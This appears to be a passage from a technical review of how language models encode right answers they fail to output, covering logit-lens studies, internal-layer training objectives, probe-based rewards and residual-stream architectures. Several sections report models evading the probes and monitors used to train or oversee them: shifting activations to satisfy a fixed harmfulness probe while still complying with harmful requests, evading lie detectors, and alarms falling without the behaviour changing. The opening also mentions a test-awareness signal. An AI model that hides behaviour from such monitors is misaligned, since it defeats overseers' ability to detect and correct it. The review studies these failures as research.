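This gives a maximum correlation of 0.12 for the pretrained 7B model and 0.30 for the final one. The observed correlation is at most about 40% of the maximum for the pretrained model and 50% for the final one, so the rise may mostly reflect more frequent mentions. The final correlation is only slightly above the 0.12 that random directions reached. The data show a weak link at every stage, but they can't show precisely how much post-training changed it.

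Nobody had asked the models whether they were in a test, and a good answer to a benchmark question doesn't need to mention it, so the models weren't failing to give a right answer. The result is relevant because little in training would have connected this signal to the text. Adding the direction to the activations made the models mention testing more often, so the signal could affect the output. This effect grew with each stage of training in the 7B model, but in the 32B model it was strongest before post-training, contrary to the abstract's claim that it grew at every stage.

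### Choosing the data, the layers and the tests

The most useful training examples are those where the right feature and the shortcut give different answers. For letter counting, these would include long words with one target letter and short words with three, with all counts equally common. Additional typical words would mostly reward the shortcut. Instruction tuning, which left most of the models in Datta and colleagues' study at about 40%, may have included few examples where the feature and the shortcut disagree.

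The examples for refitting a last layer should also be new to the model. Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly better results with held-out images than with the original training images. Memorisation could explain this. In the invented example, the model already gets every training example right from its unique details, so refitting on those examples would lead back to the same weights.

Which layers to update depends on where the answer is still decodable. If a probe finds it at the position where the model answers, changing the readout may be enough. This is harder in a language model than in a two-class image classifier, because a language model uses the same unembedding to predict every token. Changing the rows for "1", "2" and "3" to fix letter counts would also affect dates, prices and page numbers. A small update trained on a mixture of tasks is probably safer than an unembedding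 refitted on one task. If the answer is decodable only at an earlier position, the layers that should carry it forward need training too.

| Before training | Training data | Weights to update | Test on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe finds the answer at the answer position, but a shortcut decides the output | New examples, balanced so that the shortcut doesn't predict the answer | The readout, or a small update | Cases where the shortcut is wrong, and unrelated tasks |
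| A probe finds the answer only at an earlier position | Prompts that vary the distance and format between the fact and the question | The layers that should carry the answer forward | Longer distances and new formats |
| The model can continue the original text but can't answer questions about it | Reworded and reordered versions of the text, mixed with questions | The whole model, preferably during pretraining | Facts that appeared in no training question |

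The tests should report results separately for cases where two features disagree. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut by how a model performs on these cases. Results for both classes matter, because the refitted skin classifier's gain on cancers without a patch came with a similar loss on benign images.

To find out whether training changed what a model encodes or only what it outputs, researchers also need to fit a new probe after training. During the reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe fitted beforehand fell from 86% to 71%. The accuracy of probes refitted at each stage fell only to 79%, so about half of the apparent loss of information came from using an outdated probe.

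## Training the intermediate layers

Training on outputs leaves open how a model arrives at its answer. Researchers can add a second term that scores the internal states directly:

total loss = output loss + λ × internal loss

Here λ sets the weight of the internal term. That term might require a middle layer to favour the right answer, require the output to depend on a chosen part of the activations, or lower the loss when a probe gives the activations a good score.

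### Making earlier layers predict the answer

*Deep supervision* applies the output loss at intermediate layers as well as at the end. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) used it to make Llama models faster. If a middle layer already predicts the next token correctly, the model can make an *early exit* and skip the remaining layers. Ordinary models aren't suited to this because their predictions can change from layer to layer. For example, when Llama 7B wrote a line of code, the logit lens showed "range" as the top token as early as layer 7, something else between layers 22 and 26, and then "range" again.

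The early-exit loss is

loss = sum over layers of (layer's weight × cross-entropy of its logit-lens prediction)

The weights add up to 1 and grow with depth. Every layer uses the same unembedding, so the loss trains each layer to represent its prediction in a form the logit lens can decode. Elhoushi and colleagues also skipped layers at random during training, and skipped late layers most often so that the model would depend less on them. The table shows the accuracy of existing models before and after they continued pretraining them in this way.

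| | Last layer, before | Last layer, after | Middle layer, before | Middle layer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 46.0% | 43.1% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 55.2% | 53.7% | 49.2% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.5% | 60.5% | 27.6% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 65.5% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 14.8% |

In each row, the middle layer improved and the last layer got worse. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the new training data. In models trained from scratch on the same data with and without the method, last-layer accuracy fell slightly on some tasks and rose on others. The method saves time, as intended, but making the answer readable earlier didn't reliably improve the final answer.

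Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, applied a reward to a middle layer instead of a loss. For each mathematics problem, the model writes several solutions, and each one gets a score relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Ordinary reinforcement learning then makes the tokens of the right solutions more probable in the model's output. Tan and colleagues first made those tokens more probable in the logit-lens prediction of one chosen layer, then trained the output.

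In Qwen3-4B, 30 steps of this training at layer 6 raised the average score on four benchmarks to 58.5, compared with 55.1 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains in three other models were 1.0 to 3.7 points. But the 4B model's average fell to 42.1 with 50 steps and 9.9 with 70, both below its score of 47.4 before any training. In Qwen3-8B, two other choices of layer gave worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning. The 30-step setting was the best of three compared on the same benchmarks, so its advantage may be somewhat inflated.

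Neither study checked whether the models encoded right answers that they failed to give. The results show that training can change what middle layers predict, but not that it gets models to give the right answers they encode.

### Making the output follow an internal variable

*Interchange intervention training* turns activation patching into a training objective. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start with a small causal model of the task, written by the researcher. For letter counting, it could have one variable, the count, which determines the answer. The researcher also chooses which activations should represent that variable. Training then copies those activations from a source prompt into a base prompt, and the network has to answer as the causal model would after the same swap:

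loss = sum over pairs of prompts of the difference between (network's answer after the swap) and (causal model's answer after the swap)

If the base prompt asks how many i's are in "distance" and the source prompt asks the same about "distribution", the right answer after the swap is "3". The swap requires the output to use the count, whereas training a probe together with the network would only require the activations to encode it.

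Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

first number = 0.45 × input 1 + 0.05 × input 2

second number = 0.05 × input 1 + 0.5 × input 2

and answers "true" if the two numbers add up to more than 1. They add up to 1.05 when both inputs are true and to at most 0.55 otherwise, so every answer is right. Now copy the first number from a run with the inputs (true, false) into a run with (false, true). Both numbers should then stand for "true", but their sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers "false". It had relied on the small amount that each number receives from the other input. The network gave the expected answer on 26 of the 32 possible swaps, and on all 32 after a single training update.

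In tests on images, navigation commands and sentence pairs, the method did better than training probes alongside the network or adding training examples. A loss of zero guarantees that the causal model describes the network correctly with respect to the chosen variables. However, *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher has to supply the causal model or the hypothesis about where its variables are. That is feasible for letter counting but much harder for open-ended questions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for patients with type 1 diabetes, adds that the choice of location can change the results.

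### When middle layers favour the wrong answer

In the counting studies, late layers seemed to suppress a right answer. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) studied the reverse pattern, in which middle layers favour the wrong answer and late layers correct it. Deng, an independent researcher, tested 17 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The main test set has 278 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same two candidate answers and differ only in a detail, such as a "not", that reverses which one is right. At each layer, Deng uses the logit lens to measure the margin between the candidates, then subtracts one prompt's margin from the other's. This cancels any general preference for one of the candidates. The *wrong-dip* is the largest difference in the wrong direction at any layer between 25% and 90% of the network's depth.

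Here is an invented example, with margins for "yes" minus "no":

| Depth | Plain prompt (right answer "yes") | Negated prompt (right answer "no") | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |

The final difference is positive, so the wrong-dip is 0.8 and occurs at 60% depth. At that depth, adding "not" makes the model favour "yes" more strongly. Deng defines "wrong" as the opposite of the model's final output, but this makes little difference because the models answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly.

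A dip can be positive even if no layer encodes the wrong answer. If the middle layers contained nothing about the negation and the differences fluctuated between −0.3 and 0.3, the largest wrong reading could be close to 0.3. Deng therefore also copied middle-layer activations into a neutral prompt and measured which answer they made the model favour. This *causal dip* confirmed that some middle-layer states push the model toward the wrong answer.

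The size of the causal dip depended on the model's training. In Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more, the instruction-tuned versions had larger dips than the base versions. The difference was 0.140 at 3 billion parameters and 0.182 at 32 billion. In Llama 3 8B, the instruction-tuned version had a slightly smaller dip than the base version. The models' accuracy did not reveal these differences.

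### Which answers fail under compression

If late layers correct some answers, damaging those layers should break these answers first. Deng tested this with low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with an approximation that has fewer independent directions. When Deng compressed the late MLPs of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, questions with large dips in the intact model were 3 to 7 times as likely to flip to the wrong answer. In the models with 7 billion parameters, the average dip was about twice as large for questions that flipped as for those that didn't.

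Quantization, which stores all the weights at lower precision, showed no such link. Storing the weights of 7B and 8B models in 3 bits caused many failures, reducing accuracy to between 45% and 59%, but the dip had almost no correlation with which questions failed. With a milder form of quantization, the model's final margin predicted the few failures better than the dip did. This also counts against the idea that a large dip is just another sign of a narrow final margin.

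In another test, Deng gradually removed the contribution of the last 15% of layers. The 7B model's accuracy on the main test set fell only from 98% to 95%, so most answers didn't depend on a late correction. But 11% of answers flipped in the third of questions with the largest dips, compared with none in the third with the smallest. On a task that involved working out who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. An overall accuracy score would therefore not show that the damage is concentrated in the questions with the largest dips.

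The link isn't specific to late layers, however. When channels were removed from middle MLPs, the questions that Qwen and Llama began to answer incorrectly were also mainly those with large dips, although low-rank compression of the middle MLPs in the smaller models did not show this pattern. A large dip may partly indicate that the model's computation on a question is fragile in general.

It is also uncertain how far the results extend to ordinary text. On 96 longer, more natural pairs, Deng let the models write their answers freely. Before any damage, Qwen got only 69% of the pairs right and Llama only 54%, and the dip didn't clearly predict which answers flipped. The dip predicted flips again when Deng instead compared the probabilities of complete answer phrases. With the late layers' contribution reduced, 48% of Qwen's high-dip questions flipped and none of the low-dip ones did.

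### Penalising the wrong-dip

Deng then tried to train the dip away by adding a hinge penalty to the usual loss. In its simplest form,

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × average of max(0, wrong answer's lead in a middle layer)

for layers between 30% and 85% of depth. In the invented example, the plain prompt adds nothing, because "yes" leads at every layer. The negated prompt adds 0.6, 1.1 and 0.7 at depths of 40%, 60% and 80%. Unlike an early-exit loss, the penalty stops once the right answer leads, so the middle layers don't have to predict it with confidence.

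Deng fine-tuned models with small LoRA adapters, either on outputs alone or with the penalty. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on 240 new questions that shared no words with the training set. The accuracy of each fine-tuned version is averaged over three training runs.

| | No fine-tuning | Outputs only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 96.7% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Late layers compressed | 93.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
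| Middle layers compressed | 69.6% | 87.2% | 94.3% |
| Weights stored in 3 bits | 46.3% | 49.3% | 52.8% |

The penalty's advantage is clearest after the middle layers are compressed, where it averages 7 points over three runs. For each run, Deng counted the questions that only one of the two fine-tuned models got right. The counts favoured the model trained with the penalty by 36 to 6, 14 to 3 and 17 to 7 (p = 0.0000028, 0.013 and 0.064). The gains were 12.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points, so more than half of the average comes from the first run, and the third run's result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

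In the earlier results, dips predicted failures under *late* compression. Both kinds of fine-tuning almost eliminated those failures, and the improvement from the penalty appeared elsewhere. It is therefore unclear whether the penalty helped by removing the need for a late correction or by making the middle layers more robust in some other way.

Deng also compared five ways of training Qwen2.5-1.5B. All five reached their final output accuracy by step 30, but their dips kept diverging after that. Deng proposes monitoring the dip during training because it could reveal differences that output accuracy does not.

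| Training method | Final dip | Accuracy after middle-layer compression |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 0.66 | 88.7% |
| Outputs only, last quarter of layers | 0.56 | 85.0% |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.05) | 0.20 | 90.0% |
| Medium penalty (λ = 0.2) | 0.08 | 97.5% |
| Strong penalty (λ = 0.5) | 0.06 | 97.5% |

The paper describes the relationship as monotonic, but the second method had a smaller dip than the first and did worse after compression. The other three points come from the same method at different strengths. In a single comparison at 7 billion parameters, training only the last quarter of layers kept 96.3% accuracy, while the penalty kept 92.5%. Straightening the middle layers is therefore not the only way to protect a model against this kind of compression, and a smaller dip may not always mean better protection. Deng's evidence also comes only from narrow tasks with mostly one-token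 answers, and most results come from a single training run.

### Changing the measurement instead of the computation

A penalty on an internal measurement can improve the measurement without improving what the model does. Suppose the logit lens shows the right answer's logit 1 below the top wrong answer's in a middle layer. Training could make that layer add 3 to the right answer's logit and make the next layer subtract it again. The lens would then show the right answer ahead by 2, and the penalty would be zero, but the next layer's output and the model's final answer would be the same as before.

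Deng responds by measuring the trained models again, this time by transplanting their activations, because the penalty used only the logit lens. This could detect the trick just described, because if the next layer also subtracts the 3 in the neutral prompt, the transplanted state still favours the wrong answer.

| Causal dip | No fine-tuning | Outputs only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
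| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

The penalty reduced the causal dip by 67% and 70% in the two Qwen models, while training on outputs alone increased it. In Llama, the dip was small from the start. The Qwen results are good evidence that the penalty changed more than the lens reading. They are not conclusive, though, because a transplant shows what a state does in a neutral prompt, and later layers may handle the same state differently in the original prompt.

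The way the dip is measured can also change which model seems to have the problem. For Llama 3, the average dip was 0.72 with the raw logit lens but 0.023 with the causal measure. Deng warns against using the raw lens to compare model families. Even a corrected lens can mislead, since the dips shrank with a lens fitted to the test domain and returned with one fitted to general text. The same caution applies to the counting studies.

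### Rewards computed from probes

A probe can also provide the training signal. This is attractive when checking an answer is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained probes on Gemma 3 12B to detect false claims and to judge the model's attempts to retract or correct them. The reward was

reward = probe's score × legibility × relevance

where the original model judged the last two. The researchers estimate that 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing for the rewards, compared with $344,000 for a stronger model that checks claims on the web. Labels for the probe can be cheap too. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a cost of $2.43 for the 3,766 labels behind its reward probe.

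The full system of Prasad and colleagues produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model produced about 31% fewer false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect closer agreement with Gemini's judgments rather than greater accuracy.

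One comparison does suggest an encoding-use gap. The probes did almost 15 points better than Gemma's own ratings at picking the best of 256 attempted corrections. But the probes had been trained on labelled examples, whereas Gemma had only been asked for a score.

How a probe is used in training affects whether a model can satisfy it without behaving better. If gradients flow through the probe's score, the model can change its activations while writing the same text. If the score serves only as a reward, training mainly changes which texts the model writes. Prasad and colleagues used the score as a reward and ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The same text then always gets the same score, so the trained model can raise its reward only by writing something different. They acknowledge that with more training, the model might still learn to write text that misleads the probe.

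*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the riskier arrangement, with the signal flowing through the score. If z is a probe's score for an undesired property, the loss is

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × distance from the original model's outputs on ordinary requests

The first term is zero once every score is −1 or lower. When the probe's weights stayed fixed, this term reached zero but the models continued to comply with harmful requests, so the training had moved the activations without removing the behaviour. When the probe was updated after every training step, compliance fell substantially, but the models explicitly refused at most 1% of the requests, and many of their responses were disrupted text.

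The results for honesty are more encouraging. On 100 prompts that pressured Qwen3-14B to contradict its earlier answers, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe, and the responses remained coherent. The researchers used the same prompts to choose the best version of each model, so these scores are probably somewhat too high. Newly fitted probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly.

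A falling probe score is weak evidence that training has succeeded. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a training run in which the model never showed the behaviour the probe was meant to detect, so every alarm was false, but training still reduced the alarms to almost none by step 400. The probe may also detect the wrong thing. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that its detector mostly tracked whether a response was true but partly relied on spurious cues, which training could then reward. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) cites earlier work in which some probe designs resisted evasion better than others, and proposes using several probes and retraining them.

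Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate two aims that a single probe penalty can confuse. One is to stop a model from *expressing* something, and the other is to stop its output from *relying* on something that it may still encode. For reliance, one version of their penalty is

penalty = average of (change in the output per unit step along the unwanted direction)²

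They tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. With no birds on the wrong background, the training data could not provide the balanced examples needed to refit the last layer. They used 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds, to find the direction that represents the background. Penalising reliance on that direction raised accuracy on the worst group from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%.

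If the researchers kept the direction fixed, training moved the information about the background to another direction, where the penalty no longer applied. They therefore recalculated the direction regularly. They also propose checking a trained model with progressively less restricted probes:

1. If the original probe fails but a refitted linear probe works, the information has moved.
2. If only a nonlinear probe works, the information remains in a form that linear probes can't read.
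3. If no probe works at that layer, the information may still be available at another layer.

The second case occurred when they used LEACE to erase the background from a middle layer. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a refitted linear probe's to 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes worked again.

Fel and colleagues also revisited the harmfulness test and got better results by reading a fixed direction from a frozen copy of the model than by continuously updating the probes. This is consistent with the failure of fixed probes in the earlier study, because those probes had fixed weights but read activations that could change, while a frozen copy keeps both fixed.

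### A right answer that late layers suppress

None of these studies used training to remove the late suppression of a correct answer. Their training objectives would also have different effects on this failure. In the toy network introduced at the beginning, a late component lowers the margin of the correct answer, "3", from +1 to −3.

| Training signal | Effect in the toy network |
|---|---|
| Early-exit loss | The loss is 0.31 in the middle and 3.05 at the end, so before weighting, most of it still comes from the output |
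| Deng's penalty | Zero, because "3" already leads in the middle |
| Reward on the middle layer | Corrects the answer only if it raises the lead of "3" above 4 and the late component stays the same |
| Reward from a probe that grades the written answer | Favours "3", as ordinary training on right answers would |
| Interchange intervention training | Penalises the answer "1" whenever the copied count is 3 |

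Interchange intervention training fits the problem best, because a late component that always boosts "1" would fail on every swap whose target answer is not "1". But the researcher would first have to find where the model encodes the count. Copying the wrong activations could train an unrelated part of the network to produce the count.

Another of Deng's experiments comes closest to creating such a failure. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B to reverse their preferences, and both did so on every question. In Qwen, the middle layers still favoured the original answers and the late layers overrode them, while in Llama the change occurred earlier in the network. Training on outputs can therefore produce a late override, at least when the training targets contradict what the model learned before. A model like this would be a useful test case because researchers would know its original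 answers and could check whether an internal objective restores them on questions outside the training set.

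## Architectures that keep earlier information available

The training objectives above change what a transformer's layers compute but not how the layers are connected, so later layers can still read only the sum of earlier layers' outputs in the residual stream. Some newer architectures let later layers select among those outputs, and others run the same layers several times. Either change could help a model use an answer that it encodes too early or too late. Several of these designs have improved loss and benchmark scores, but these measures assess only the model's outputs, so they can't show whether the encoding-use gap has narrowed.

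### What the residual sum hides

Suppose the residual stream has just two numbers, the logits of "1" and "3". For the word "distribution", an early layer A adds (1, 3), which favours the right answer. A later layer B adds (3, −1), as it does for every word. Without the embedding and normalisation, the total is

(1, 3) + (3, −1) = (4, 2)

and the model answers "1". A's output is still part of the sum, but the unembedding receives only (4, 2). It would receive the same vector if each layer had added (2, 1), in which case neither would have favoured "3".

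If B instead added (−1, −3), the stream would be (0, 0), and no later layer could recover what A had computed. In a real stream, a copy might remain in a direction that the unembedding ignores, like the third number in the toy network.

*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes another way that earlier information can fade. The stream grows with depth, but each layer reads a copy rescaled to a standard size, so any single contribution becomes a smaller part of what later layers read. For example, a vector of length 1 is about 10% of a stream of length 10 but only about 1% of a stream of length 100. Later layers can compensate by producing larger outputs, and the team observed such growth in its standard model.

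### Three ways to select earlier outputs

DenseFormer (2024) gives each layer a weighted sum of all earlier outputs. Weights of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B would give (1.4, 2.2), so the model would answer "3". Training fixes the weights for all prompts, so the model can't rely on A for letter counts and on B for other questions.

*Hyper-connections* replace the single stream with several parallel ones. If X is a matrix with one column per stream, each layer computes

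layer input = X × reading weights

new X = X × mixing matrix + layer output × writing weights

A could write to one stream and B to another, so that a later layer could read A's output alone. The weights can depend on the streams' current contents. However, the mixing matrix can gradually make the streams more similar. If each layer moves 10% of each of two streams into the other, the difference between them shrinks to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its original size after ten layers. A variant called mHC (manifold-constrained hyper-connections) requires the rows and columns of the mixing matrix to sum to approximately 1, which keeps repeated mixing from amplifying the signal.

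Attention Residuals apply the attention mechanism to layers instead of tokens. Each layer has a learned query vector *q* and computes

weight of output i = exp(q · kᵢ) / sum over all earlier outputs j of exp(q · kⱼ)

layer input = sum of (weight of output i × output i)

where *kᵢ* is output i rescaled to a standard size. The embedding counts as the first output. The query stays fixed after training, but the outputs it is compared with depend on the prompt, so the weights do too.

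In the two-number example, the rescaled outputs are (0.45, 1.34) for A and (1.34, −0.45) for B. A query of (0, 1) therefore gives A a weight of 0.86 and B a weight of 0.14. The weighted sum is (1.3, 2.4), which favours "3". But if A adds (3, 1) for a word with one i, the same query gives (3.0, 0.4), and the model correctly answers "1".

The full version has to keep every earlier output. A block version keeps less. It divides the layers into about eight blocks, adds up the outputs within each block and selects among the totals. If A and B are in the same block, later blocks again receive only their sum, (4, 2). The block version therefore helps only if the answer is computed in one block and overridden in another.

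### Gains in loss and benchmark scores

The Kimi Team trained models of five sizes, and both versions of Attention Residuals had a lower loss than the standard design at every size. The team estimates that the block version matches a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the improvement with learning rates tuned separately for each method. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) also reported gains, but the same researchers' earlier paper, *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), reported worse results than the standard design at larger sizes. The table shows results on held-out text, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

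| | Measure | Standard | Attention Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Team, 528 million active parameters | Loss | 1.719 | 1.693 (block), 1.692 (full) |
| González-Martínez and colleagues, 400 million | Perplexity | 12.73 | 12.12 (block), 12.35 (full) |
| González-Martínez and colleagues, 1.5 billion | Perplexity | 9.48 | 9.26 (block) |
| *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, 1 billion | Loss | 2.894 | 2.759 (full, one query) |
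| *Delta Attention Residuals*, 1 billion | Perplexity | 29.70 | 31.76 (block), 33.36 (full) |
| *Delta Attention Residuals*, 7.6 billion | Perplexity | 17.43 | 18.58 (block) |

The negative results are probably weak evidence about the original design, because Luo and colleagues used their own implementation. It selects among running totals of the stream, whereas the Kimi Team's formula selects among separate outputs. In the two-number example, Luo and colleagues' version would choose between (1, 3) and (4, 2) instead of between (1, 3) and (3, −1). Running totals from neighbouring layers are very similar, and in deep layers the largest weight fell to about 0.2, so the model was mostly averaging them. Training was also short, at about 0.3 billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 100 billion for the 1.5-billion-parameter models in *Depth Memory*.

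It is less clear that the weights need to depend on the prompt. In the Kimi Team's comparison at one model size, DenseFormer had a loss of 1.767, no better than the standard design's 1.766, while full Attention Residuals reached 1.737. The team takes this as evidence for prompt-dependent weights. But when they replaced the query in Attention Residuals with fixed learned weights, the loss was 1.749. Fixed weights therefore achieved more than half of the improvement, so something else must explain why DenseFormer achieved none. On the same model, mHC reached 1.747.

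The largest benchmark comparison in the Kimi Team's report used models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The block version raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 36.9% to 44.4%. Scores also rose in mathematics (53.5% to 57.1%) and trivia recall (69.9% to 71.8%). The team suggests that selection helps most with multi-step reasoning, where later layers build on earlier results. However, accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which also take several steps, rose by only 0.7 points, and the MMLU-Pro score didn't change. By contrast, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports gains of 4.9 points on GSM8K and about 3 on MMLU-Pro in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. The benefit seems real, but it isn't consistently largest for one kind of task.

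Kimi's open K3 model uses Attention Residuals at a much larger scale, with 2.8 trillion parameters. This shows that training with the design is feasible at that size, but it doesn't show how the design compares with a standard model of the same size.

González-Martínez and colleagues also tested their own design, which stores earlier outputs in a fixed-size memory and adds what it retrieves to the ordinary residual stream. It had the lowest perplexity at both sizes, 12.08 and 9.15. In shorter test runs, its perplexity was 0.78 lower than the standard model's. When layers received only the retrieved information, without the stream, perplexity was about 1.1 higher than the standard model's, so in this design the retrieved information helped only when added to the stream.

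In Attention Residuals, the weights are positive and add up to 1, so a layer can ignore an earlier output but can't subtract it. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) describes an 8.9-billion-parameter model that can also give earlier states negative weights. The model reached OLMo 3 7B's final training loss with 51.3% as many tokens. It also had more parameters, an extra module and a new training objective, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the connections to earlier states.

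### Selecting layers only at the output

A model can also keep its ordinary layers and select among them just before it answers. Vessio (2025), in *LAYA*, does this for image classifiers. A small network reads all the layers' representations and assigns each a weight, and the classifier receives

combined representation = sum over layers of (weight for this image × adapted representation)

where a learned adapter converts each layer's representation to a common size. CALRD, the decoding method for text that contradicts an image, chose an intermediate layer by a fixed rule, whereas LAYA learns its weights from labelled images.

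Vessio compared LAYA with an ordinary last-layer classifier, a method that gives each layer a fixed weight, and a small network that reads all layers side by side.

| Accuracy | Last layer | Fixed weights | LAYA | All layers side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 88.3% | 88.1% | 88.3% | 87.9% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 71.1% | 71.4% | 72.1% | 71.6% |
| Painting styles | 66.5% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 81.7% |

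The large gain on painting styles came from a network that had been trained on general images and whose layers Vessio then kept frozen. Its middle layers apparently contained information about style that a simple classifier couldn't read from the last layer. But the last-layer classifier had no adapter, so some of the gain may come from the extra trainable parts. The network had also never been trained to recognise styles, so the result doesn't show a model failing to give an answer it was trained to give.

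Selection helped little when Vessio trained the whole network for the task. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the weight went to the last stage, so the model behaved much like an ordinary classifier. Selection could also go wrong, as with abstract expressionist paintings, where the weight was almost entirely on the last layer when the answer was right but moved toward layer 7 when it was wrong.

### Running the same layers again

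Access to earlier outputs doesn't help if a model obtains a fact too late to use it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) studied two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Models tended to identify John Lennon in early layers and his spouse in later ones. If a model identifies Lennon too late, the layers that could retrieve his spouse may already have run.

The researchers tested this by copying an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and rerunning the model from there. This corrected some wrong answers. They counted a question as corrected if any of the copies they tried produced the right answer, so the results show that a useful copy existed but not that the model could have chosen it.

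Suppose layers 10 to 15 can turn "John Lennon" into "Yoko Ono", but the model identifies Lennon only at layer 18. Attention Residuals would let layer 25 read the output of layer 12, but layer 12 produced that output before the model had identified Lennon. The model needs to apply the *weights* of layer 12 to Lennon's identity. A looped model can do this because it passes its activations through the same layers several times. Written reasoning has a similar effect, since once a model has written "John Lennon", it can process the name from the first layer onward.

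*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that make up to four passes through the same layers. After training on 7.7 trillion tokens, they matched models of up to 12 billion parameters on a range of benchmarks. With four passes, the 2.6-billion-parameter model does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters, so looping mainly saves memory for weights rather than computation. In controlled experiments, the looped models were better at manipulating knowledge but didn't store more of it.

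One would expect this if looping helps a model use facts it already stores. But better manipulation may also mean combining two facts into an answer that the activations didn't previously encode. As with written reasoning, a probe applied before the extra passes would help to distinguish these explanations. The paper also reports that Ouro's intermediate steps agree with its final outputs more closely than written reasoning does. Agreement alone doesn't show that the model makes better use of the right answer, because the intermediate steps and the output could share the same error.

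Looping doesn't necessarily remove an override either. If A and B each add the same vector in all four passes, the total is (16, 8) and the model still answers "1", by a larger margin than before. Another pass helps only if the output of earlier passes changes what the layers add.

### Memory, speed and stability

Attention Residuals add few parameters, but layers have to read and store more. The Kimi Team estimates that each layer of a typical large model moves the equivalent of 3 activation vectors through memory per token in the standard design, 5.5 in the block version, 24 in the full version and 34 in mHC with four streams. With the block version, training took less than 4% longer on models split across devices, and responses took less than 2% longer. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* gives about the same overheads for K3.

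Those figures depend on careful engineering. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* notes that a simple implementation of the full version triples the activations stored during training, while the block version can avoid the increase by recomputing some of them. In *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, training ran at 20% to 50% of the standard speed before the researchers wrote specialised code, and at 55% to 88% afterwards. They estimate that using their method at 1 billion parameters is equivalent to training with 1.7 times as much computation. At 55% of the standard speed, the extra training time would cancel that gain.

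These designs can also make training less stable. To avoid erratic training, the Kimi Team had to start every query at zero, which gives all earlier outputs equal weight at first. A second experiment in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* used web text and random starting queries, and the single-query version did worse than the standard design at 1 billion parameters. González-Martínez and colleagues cite evidence that unconstrained hyper-connections become less stable as models grow, a problem that mHC's constraint is meant to address.

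### Access does not force use

All of these designs make some information or computation more accessible, but training on outputs doesn't require a model to use it. In the Kimi Team's models, each layer gave the most weight to the output just before it. Some layers also gave weight to much earlier outputs, and the embedding kept some weight throughout, so the models used the new connections. The weights don't show whether those connections carried answers that a standard model would have failed to use.

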